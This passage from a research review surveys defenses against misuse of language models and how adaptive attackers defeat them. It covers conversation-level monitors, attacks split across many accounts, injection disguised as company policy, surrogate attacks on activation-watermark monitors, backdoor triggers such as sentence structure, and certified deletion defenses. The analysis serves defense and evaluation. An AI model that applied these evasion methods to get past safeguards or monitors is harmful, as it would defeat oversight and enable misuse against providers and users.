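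Monitors catch more of these attacks when they read the whole conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested language models as monitors on records of an AI agent carrying out harmful tasks, each of which the user had split into three to thirteen requests. With false alarms on at most 10% of harmless records, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the attacks, and one that saw the whole conversation caught 95.6%. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) also reports high recall and very few false alarms for a monitor that follows a whole session of image requests, in which individually innocent pictures together form a hateful story.

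These monitors are much worse at finding the harmful step than at detecting an attack. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each record, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of attacks raised its first alarm inside the window only 16.6% of the time. Telling it to judge the agent's current action raised this to 43.3%, and the best monitor, which first extracts suspicious quotations, reached 49.5%. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm still stops the attack, but it would be a serious problem for a defense meant to remove the harmful step and let the rest of the work continue.

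An early alarm can also interrupt someone who would have received nothing harmful. When Pramod and colleagues changed the records so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the changed records. The 10% allowance for false alarms is generous, given that Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of exchanges, and nobody has shown that these monitors would catch as much at that rate. The test used fixed records written by a single model, with no attacker trying to evade the monitor.

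### Splitting a request over several accounts

A monitor can only combine requests that it can link to each other. If the attacker uses many sessions on one account, the provider can keep a record for each user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two kinds of record. One keeps a user's most recent prompts, so an attacker can push earlier prompts out of it by asking harmless questions. The other keeps the most suspicious prompts, however old, and is more robust to added distractions.

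Attackers can also split a harmful task across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one model knows the harmful goal and gives small, ordinary-looking jobs to other models in separate accounts. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier ones. The attack still worked on a set of difficult hacking exercises, where the coordinating model solved none alone but between 37% and 40% with help from stronger models that didn't know the goal.

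Their defense groups similar requests from different accounts. When the sum of the highest suspicion scores in a group passes a threshold, a language model reviews the most suspicious requests together. In traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every one from the attack, this caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the standard monitor at the same false-alarm rate of 1.47%. The gain is modest, and at that rate the monitor refuses about 1.5 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. That ratio would be higher in real traffic, where attacks make up a far smaller share.

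Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups, so Brown and colleagues had the monitor check several neighboring groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that the red-teamers reused across accounts, but Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem.

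Under some conditions, no monitor could distinguish an attacker from harmless users. Suppose three accounts each ask about one part of a secret sauce recipe: an ingredient, a temperature and a cooking time. They could belong to three home cooks or to one competitor. If the provider can't link the accounts, it receives the same requests in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat the cooks and the competitor alike. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result, which applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power who knows exactly what each request is for.

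The provider can limit this problem if cooks ask from long-standing accounts and competitors from new ones, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. If cooks also use new accounts, stronger protection always means refusing more cooks. A competitor who can try again after each refusal gradually learns what gets through. Sun and colleagues prove that in this case, for any low limit on false refusals, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

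They also tested ten defenses on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. None stopped the attacks while keeping refusals to at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task new to the defenses, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

This result is much bleaker than Brown and colleagues', and differences in the harmless traffic probably explain most of the gap. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web conversations, so related pieces of an attack had something unusual in common. Sun and colleagues compared each piece of an attack with harmless requests for the same thing. Which comparison is more realistic depends on how often ordinary users ask for what an attacker needs. Sun and colleagues argue that where such requests are common, a provider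 needs evidence from outside the text, such as reliable identity checks, or a way to make new accounts expensive.

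## What research on adversarial-example detectors found

Spam filters and image classifiers faced adaptive attackers long before chatbots did. Researchers proposed many detectors, and most that caught known attacks failed once someone attacked the detector itself. The failures include image defenses that shrank suspicious pixels and a text defense that deleted suspicious words, which worked much like today's token-level defenses.

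### Good words in spam

Early statistical spam filters gave each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. They blocked a message if the sum of its words' weights exceeded a threshold. Spammers responded with good-word attacks, which pad a message with words from ordinary mail.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 5. An advertisement containing three words with weights of 3, 2 and 2 scores 7, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds six office words with weights of −0.5 each, the score falls to 4 and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. The detector that Bosco and Srinivasan tested had the same weakness at first.

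### Ten detectors for altered images

Early research on classifier security mostly concerned linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as these filters did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined detectors for neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might alter a photo of a cat so that it looks unchanged to people but the classifier labels it a truck. Attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had mostly failed, so researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead.

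Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small color photos. Their attack starts from an image x and looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small, the second is low when the classifier gives x′ the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two. To beat a detector, the attacker needs a version of ℓ that is low only when x′ also passes the detector.

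One way to get this is to treat "adversarial" as an extra class. If Zⱼ is the classifier's score for class j, and the detector's score D is positive when it fires, the extra class gets the score

(D(x′) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x′)

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins, which means the detector has flagged the image. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and the image passes. The attacker can run the usual attack on the enlarged classifier, and any image that gets the desired label has also evaded the detector.

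One of the detectors caught attacks with 98% accuracy when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker used the combined objective, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector used the classifier's hidden layers as input, much like a probe on hidden states. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of stronger ones, with false alarms on 28% of natural images. An attacker who targeted it directly could fool both it and the classifier with changes too small to see.

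Five of the ten detectors made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. Attackers didn't always need access to the detector. Those who trained their own copy of the hidden-layer detector on different data could find images that fooled the original up to 98% of the time.

The most effective detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the predictions disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first tried to account for this detector in their attack, but it still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to an objective that was hard to optimize. With a better objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, which were still invisible. An adaptive attack can therefore fail because it is poorly designed, even when the defense is weak.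 This may also be why the automated search failed against PISanitizer.

### Properties of the attacks then in use

Many of the detectors relied on a property that seemed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of patterns ranked by how much they vary across a dataset. The patterns that vary least had unusually large weights in adversarial images of digits.

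Carlini and Wagner found that this difference came from how MNIST was made. Its digits sit in the middle of a larger square, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The attacks in use changed every pixel a little, including those on the border. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photos have no empty border.

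Another detector measured how typical an image's hidden-layer values were of its supposed class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version of an image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. The detector worked on MNIST, but an attacker who targeted it could still evade it by making changes that people might begin to notice.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known intrinsic difference between adversarial and natural images. The detectors had learned the features of existing attacks, and new attacks did not have to share them. Perplexity filters for language models have had similar trouble because they flag gibberish, which the first automated suffix attacks produced but later attacks can avoid.

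### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

In response to the criticism, researchers tested more of their new defenses against adaptive attacks. The share rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

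Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

A common problem was that the attack's objective didn't match what counted as success. Suppose a selector marks any token that scores above 0.5, and a researcher tests it by searching for a prompt with the lowest possible average score. The search might bring the average down to 0.1 but leave one token at 0.9, which the selector catches. Because a prompt with a low average can still have a token above 0.5, the search may never find one that gets through, however long it runs, and the defense then appears robust.

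One strategy that worked against many detectors was to imitate a natural input. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the original image until its values in some hidden layer match those of the ordinary one. A detector that reads that layer then has little basis for telling the two apart. The equivalent attack on a selector that reads hidden states would use a harmful prompt whose hidden states resemble those of a harmless one. Liu and colleagues call a similar attack an open challenge for TrajGuard.

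### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an attack sounds easier than giving the right answer in spite of it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and is robust at distance ε. This means that for every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Somebody could then use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

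1. Run the detector on the altered image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

If x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x, the search always finds something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality

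d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust at that distance and accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. This code can detect up to two errors but correct only one. A receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong, whether one digit changed or two, but has to assume that only one changed in order to recover the right message.

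Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one paper claimed that its detector had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best existing one had 30%. Either the detector's designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or they had tested it with attacks that were too weak. Another paper claimed that its detector worked on MNIST against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes of that size could often turn one digit into another.

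The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. The implied classifier is also impractical, because its second step requires a search that may take far too long. Robust classification might be easier with unlimited computing time, which would make the claims about detectors less surprising. Tramèr doubts that it is easier, because the number of training examples seems to limit robustness more than computing power does, and the construction needs no extra examples.

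The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the size of a patch on an image does not. Changing a small patch in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right takes two small steps, but a single patch covering both would fill most of the image.

The number of changed tokens obeys the inequality, so the theorem applies to attackers who can change only a few tokens of a text. If a detector were robust to any ten changes, there would also be a slow classifier robust to any five. The theorem provides little information about attackers who rewrite a whole prompt. It may be more useful as a warning about selective defenses, because deleting the bad tokens and answering the rest is closer to correcting errors than to detecting them, and in the theorem, correction works only against changes half as large as those that can be detected.

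### Suppressing suspicious patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't alter every pixel a camera records, but can print anything on the sticker. Two early defenses against such adversarial patches tried to find the patch and suppress it, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

Digital Watermarking computed how strongly each pixel affected the classifier's loss and masked out dense regions of influential pixels. This is much the same signal that Token Highlighter uses to score tokens. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) relied instead on the fact that neighboring pixels in a patch tend to differ sharply. If g(x) measures those differences on a scale from 0 to 1, the defense replaces the image x with

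x̂ = x · (1 − λ g(x))

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a pixel of 0.8 where g is 0.9 shrinks to 0.08, while the same pixel in a smooth area hardly changes. Token Highlighter also shrinks what it selects.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) first replicated most of the good results reported for the two defenses. They then repeated the attack, this time including the defense in the attacker's optimization. The table shows how often the classifier was still right.

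| Patch size in pixels | Smoothing, original attack | Smoothing, adapted attack | Watermarking, original attack | Watermarking, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The smallest patch covered about 2% of the image, and the attacker could place patches only in the corners. Chiang and colleagues adapted the attack to each defense with a simple change. For smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing step. Masking has no useful gradient, so for watermarking they applied the mask when running the classifier but ignored it when computing how to improve the patch. The designers of the smoothing defense had claimed that it resisted the technique used against watermarking.

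The defenses also had trouble with clean images. *Local Gradients Smoothing* found that watermarking lowered accuracy on clean images by 22.8%, because when there was no patch, the most influential pixels belonged to the object in the photo. Geng and colleagues had the same problem when they used the user's instruction to search for injections.

This is a close precedent for selecting tokens by gradients or attention, but the attackers knew the model's weights and could adjust pixels smoothly, advantages that many attackers of language models lack.

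### Deleting words that don't fit

Backdoor attacks are a closer precedent in text. The attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a text contains a certain trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Early triggers were often nonsense words inserted into otherwise normal sentences.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, describe a defense that deletes such words before the model reads the text. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to compute the perplexity of the sentence, p₀, and its perplexity without word i, pᵢ. The suspicion score of the word is

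fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

If a sentence has a perplexity of 200 with a nonsense word and 50 without it, the word scores 150. The defense deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold.

ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points across several attacks and datasets, and accuracy on clean text fell by only about one point. Mistakes were still unavoidable because the scores of harmless words and triggers overlapped. In Qi and colleagues' examples, "soccer" in a harmless film review scored 86.90, slightly higher than one of the triggers.

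In one test on film reviews, ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 attacks, and all 222 succeeded. When it deleted the trigger, 18.1% of the attacks still succeeded, partly because the model also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews. The identity for gated defenses gives the overall rate:

0.243 × 100% + 0.757 × 18.1% = 38.1%

Misses therefore account for about 24 of the 38 points. Deleting other words made no difference when the trigger remained.

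Attackers soon made triggers harder to single out. *BadPre* (2021) put two trigger words side by side. ONION usually removed only one, because it tests one word at a time and deleting either leaves the other in place. Spreading an instruction over two emails could defeat CausalArmor for the same reason. *RAP* (2021) points out that a trigger that is a natural sentence hardly changes perplexity, so there is no outlier to delete.

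*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), which shares many authors with ONION, used sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing model rewrote some of the training sentences to open with a subordinate clause. For example, "The soup was cold when it arrived" might become "When the soup arrived, it was cold". The victim model learned to associate that structure with the attacker's chosen label. Every word is ordinary and fits its context, so a defense that deletes out-of-place words has nothing to remove. Without a defense, the attack succeeded almost every time. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time against a defense that cut the success rate of attacks with inserted triggers to about 50%.

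Later work found the same pattern. *SynGhost* (2024) reports that on film reviews, ONION removed almost all word triggers, but attacks that used sentence structure still succeeded between 75% and 98.75% of the time. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses emotional style as the trigger. On a news dataset, its attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time after ONION cleaned the text, while another attack's success rate fell to between 26% and 50%.

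Defenders can also rewrite whole sentences instead of individual tokens. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) tested two such defenses. Translating each sentence into another language and back weakened three older attacks but not the paper's own. The other defense, which specifically removed the trigger's sentence structure, worked fairly well, but its designers had to know which property of a sentence the attackers would use.

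Backdoors probably make evasion look easier than it is for other attackers. A backdoor attacker poisons the training data, which teaches the model to respond to almost any feature the attacker chooses. Qi and colleagues altered between 20% and 30% of the training examples. Someone writing a jailbreak or an injection has to use features the model already responds to. One of these is meaning, which is hard to defend against because the same meaning can be expressed in many different sentence structures.

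### The Attacker Moves Second

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied this kind of testing to 12 defenses for language models. Three change the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four use classifiers to filter out suspicious inputs, and two rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. None of them deletes or weakens selected tokens. The filters are the most relevant because they decide whether to block an input, although they judge the text as a whole.

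The main automated attack is a search. A language model proposes several versions of an injection, the defended system runs them, and another model rates how close each came to succeeding. The first model then improves on some of the earlier versions. Against the filters, the attacker also sees the detector's score. The table shows results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The last column is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search failed after 800 queries.

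| Defense | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Search success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The first four defenses listed are filters. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack only from 13 to 46. The agent also completed barely half as many tasks with PIGuard as without a defense, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would resist attacks as well with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

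MELON is one of the two defenses with a secret test. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On another model, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. When the attacker did know, the search found injections that applied only to the user's real task, and succeeded 95% of the time.

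Many of the injections that got past the filters presented the attacker's action as a routine procedure or company policy. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag text like this without also flagging a lot of harmless text. The experts who attacked CommandSans got a command past its tagger by rewording it in a similar way.

People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors people, because hundreds of them might try the same combination and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

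### Replies and later tests

Results from other tests are mostly similar, though the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed eight injection defenses, each more than half the time. In tests by He and colleagues, the gap between static and adaptive attacks was much smaller than in those by Nasr and colleagues, and on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 11.5 percentage points.

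*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it prevented leaks, with none in 15,000 attacks. A designer who knows the secret in advance can write such a check, but it's much harder to write one for harmful advice in general.

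Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because those defenses would block their attacks by design in most of the cases they used. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) responds with a protocol for testing defenses that control an agent's actions instead of inspecting text. The protocol requires an attacker who knows the policy, and the paper leaves open how such defenses would perform in a strong test.

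Newer models seem harder to attack quickly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 3.6 with the protections that Google's cloud service adds. An existing attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and an adaptive one succeeded in 6 of 80 with a budget of 25 queries. By comparison, the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually attacked successfully within 13 queries. But 25 queries is a small budget, and the paper states that prompt injection is not solved.

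The best evidence on selective defenses is still PIArena, where PISanitizer usually failed against an adaptive attack. *MINE* (2026) reports a better outcome for a newer filter that removes irrelevant spans of text. Its designers used full knowledge of their method to write an attack that planted two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of it. They report that MINE removed the planted text and kept the evidence needed to answer the question, while the other defenses either let many attacks through or made the answers much less accurate. This test is more demanding than many defenses get, but the attack is a single fixed design by the people who built the filter, and almost all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed adaptive tests of their own.

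### How well the record transfers to language

Gradient attacks are harder to run on text than on images, which helps the defender, because an attacker can adjust a pixel by a small amount but has to replace a token with a different one. A well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues call such attacks unreliable and used one against only one of the 12 defenses they studied. A defense that has withstood only gradient attacks has therefore passed a much weaker test in text than it would have in images.

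The attacker gains more from the freedom to rewrite. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, so a detector that forces larger changes is useful even if the attack still succeeds. A person writing a jailbreak can replace every word, because nobody compares the result with an original. Forcing twice as many word changes does little to hinder an attacker who uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. This freedom also explains how an attack can succeed after 13 queries when a gradient search needs thousands.

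On the other hand, an attack on a language model usually has to accomplish more than an attack on an image classifier. In the image experiments, the attacker needed one wrong label out of ten. An injection has to make an agent take a specific action, and a jailbreak has to produce an answer that is correct and useful. The disguises that got past Anthropic's separate classifiers made the model noticeably worse at science questions, although the drop is smaller for stronger models.

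Defenders also have better detectors than they did in 2017. The signals that separated adversarial images from natural ones had no meaning to people, and an attacker could change them without affecting anything else. A language model that judges a prompt can consider what the prompt asks for, which the attacker can't change without giving up the goal. This advantage applies mostly to detectors that judge a whole request or conversation. A selector that looks for odd words or unusual attention is more like the image detectors that failed.

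Finally, many published attacks depend on feedback. A provider can suspend an account after repeated alarms, which would make a search with hundreds of queries difficult. An attacker who sends an injection by email may never learn whether it worked, but can practice on a private copy of a similar assistant, much as Carlini and Wagner fooled a detector by training a detector of their own.

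## Making the selector harder to evade

An attacker who practices on a private copy of the selector benefits only if the copy makes the same mistakes as the original, so one defense is to make the selector hard to copy. Designers have also combined selectors that fail on different attacks, tried every possible deletion, passed on only text they already trust, and limited what an attack can do once the selector has missed it. Unlike always-on hardening, all of these methods keep some form of selection, and a provider could use most of them alongside a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together.

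### A monitor with a secret key

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to draw a random direction w in the space of hidden states. The provider then fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states point toward w when it writes a harmful answer and away from w when it writes a harmless one. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions limits side effects.

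To check an answer of n tokens, the monitor computes

T = Σₜ (t/n) · cos(hₜ, w) / Σₜ (t/n)

and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold. Later tokens count for more because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. If four tokens have cosines of −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, T is 0.39, while their plain average is only 0.25.

An ordinary probe relies on a direction that the model already has, so attackers can find nearly the same direction by training their own probe. They can't find w that way. In 3,600 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3,600, or 0.017, so avoiding one direction does little to avoid another.

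The attacker in this threat model knows the method, can download the original model, and can query the fine-tuned one without limit, but doesn't have the key and never learns whether an answer raised an alarm. The attacker's best plan is to build a surrogate monitor with a different key and look for prompts that get past it.

Aremu and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN, a search that evolves the text placed before a harmful request. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor missed when it flagged 1% of harmless answers.

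| Monitor | Ordinary search | Search against a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasize that 37% is less than half the rate for any other monitor. But the surrogate search did worse against the watermark than the ordinary search did, and an attacker can still use the ordinary one. It is more relevant to compare each monitor's worst result, which is 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. The watermark is still an improvement, but a much smaller one. Aremu and colleagues say the rate dropped because evading one key doesn't carry over to another, which would explain why the surrogate didn't help the attacker but not why it hurt.

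The comparison between the two probes is more convincing. A surrogate raised the evasion rate against the unkeyed probe by 18 points, as expected if any retrained probe finds the same direction. Using more surrogates didn't seem to help against the watermark. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 got past four surrogate keys at once, and 6 of those (37.5%) also got past a fifth key. With only 16 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. Some answers apparently align only weakly with any key, and changing the key doesn't help with those.

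Fine-tuning lowered scores on seven benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and the check adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. The larger drawback is that the alarm has to stay silent. If the provider used it to block answers, an attacker would learn something about the real monitor from each refusal, and Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor. The method therefore suits a provider who wants to find misuse afterward and suspend accounts, but it doesn't stop the first harmful answer.

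### Reading several layers

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) addresses the blind spots of detectors that read a single layer. In one model they tested, harmful requests presented as fiction were usually detectable from the early layers but mostly not from the last ones. Their detector, Sentinel, combines layers with different blind spots.

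Sentinel first trains a probe on each layer's hidden state for the last token of the prompt, and discards layers where the probe does poorly. It then measures how well each remaining layer detects harmful prompts under various disguises. Suppose three layers score (0.9, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) on two disguises. The first two profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so keeping both layers would add little, while the third has a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the first. Sentinel would keep the third layer and one of the first two. A small classifier then reads the hidden states of all the chosen layers together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layers are 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

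Liu and colleagues attacked Sentinel with full knowledge of its layers, weights and threshold, using a gradient search for a suffix that would make a harmful prompt look harmless. Against a version with one layer, the search always succeeded, in 13 steps on average. Against the full version, the success rate rose from 17% to at most 58% over 500 steps. Changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones. This resembles the attacker's dilemma that PISanitizer relies on, except that here both of the conflicting requirements come from the detector.

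Combining layers made the search harder, but an evasion rate of 58% doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that such attacks are effectively infeasible. A better search might succeed more often. This one tried to lower each layer's score, but an attacker only has to fool Sentinel's final classifier, which makes a single decision from all the chosen layers. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in tests of image defenses. However, the search aimed only to fool the detector, so some of the successful prompts may no longer have worked as jailbreaks.

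Another test required the attacker to keep the prompt's hidden states close to those of the original, refused request. The search for such a prompt failed consistently, but this is weak evidence for Sentinel because a real attacker has no reason to accept that requirement.

Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt. Its false alarm rate is harder to judge, because Liu and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of home scenes. It generalized surprisingly well to some attacks, flagging 91% of a set of jailbreaks and classifying conversations with 97% accuracy when the harmful intent was spread over several turns. But on a mixed collection that included tweets, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the model. On text like this, it would have to miss many attacks or interrupt many harmless users.

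### Trying every deletion

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which only has to recognize the harmful request in a prompt, whereas a selector normally has to recognize the text that an attacker has added. Erase-and-check deletes each set of tokens that the attacker might have added, one set at a time, and runs a safety filter on each resulting version. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the whole prompt.

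Suppose a user gets a five-token request for the secret sauce recipe past the filter by appending three tokens of gibberish. The filter also passes the versions with one or two tokens removed from the end. When the defense removes all three gibberish tokens, only the plain request remains, and the filter flags it.

Suppose the filter flags a request P by itself, and an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens. One of the deletions removes exactly α and leaves P, so the defense is guaranteed to flag P + α, however the attacker found α. The defense therefore catches at least as many harmful requests with such suffixes as the filter catches without them. This minimum was 92% of a standard set of harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a small trained classifier.

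Each extra check gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" looks more alarming when it is cut off after "kill a". Kumar and colleagues trained their classifier on shortened harmless prompts to reduce such errors. When allowing for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defense labeled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

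The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. The table gives approximate numbers for a 100-token prompt, with up to 20 added tokens in each block.

| Added text | Growth in checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| One block anywhere | nd | 2,000 |
| Two blocks anywhere | (nd)² | 4 million |
| Up to 20 separate tokens anywhere | nᵈ | More than 10²⁰ |

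Scattering 20 added tokens through a prompt therefore makes the guarantee require too much computation to be practical, even if the harmful request remains intact. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that check only some deletions. One caught more than 90% of suffix attacks with 30% of the checks, but these versions lose the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't cover a request whose harm is in its overall meaning, like the role-play prompts that Pratap and colleagues tested. More computation doesn't help, because such a request may contain no plain harmful request P for deletion to uncover. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who adds more than d tokens or rewords the request until the filter misses it.

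*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a static test of erase-and-check with a limit of 20 tokens and Llama Guard as the filter. Jailbreaks prepared against four undefended models succeeded between 0% and 25% of the time on the same models with the defense added. The higher rates are consistent with the proof, but they show that attacks it doesn't cover can still succeed.

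### Passing on only trusted passages

The defenses so far let text through unless a selector flags it. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) reverses this default for chatbots that answer questions from a company's own documents. The company has checked the documents, so the danger comes from the user.

One component, the highlighter, reads the user's question and picks relevant passages from the documents. An ordinary program checks that each passage appears there word for word. A second model, the summarizer, receives only these passages and turns them into an answer. It doesn't receive the question, so a jailbreak there can't reach it directly.

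Cherubin and Paverd tested this with 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier prompt-injection competition. The prompts were meant to make the system call an email tool. They worked on an ordinary chatbot 81% of the time and on the highlighter alone 93% of the time, but never on the complete system. The highlighter is as easy to hijack as any other model, but it can only pass on text from the company's documents.

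An attacker who knows the documents could still use a hijacked highlighter to pick out single words and form a new message. From a page about reimbursements, for example, it might select words that together announce that the user has won a voucher. To prevent this, Cherubin and Paverd require each passage to be an unbroken run of at least a minimum number of words, with no overlap between passages. With a minimum of five, the attacker can't select a word without also including at least four words around it. They support this defense with a worked example but don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

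The rule also reduces the number of possible inputs. A 1,000-word document has about 500,000 unbroken passages, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose individual words. For any input, at most 1/β outputs can each have a probability of β or more, so at most two can each have a probability of one half or more. If the summarizer receives one passage, an attacker can therefore get at most about a million different answers with at least that probability. Cherubin and Paverd suggest that a company could scan its documents in advance for dangerous passages. Scanning would be harder if the summarizer combined passages, because 500,000 passages make more than 100 billion pairs.

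The count also doesn't measure whether the remaining answers are safe. For example, a policy might read "Employees on probation cannot take paid leave until June." Its last five words, "take paid leave until June", satisfy a five-word minimum but suggest almost the opposite. A higher minimum would make such misleading cuts rarer, and even a ten-word minimum excluded only about 1% of the passages in the version it affected most.

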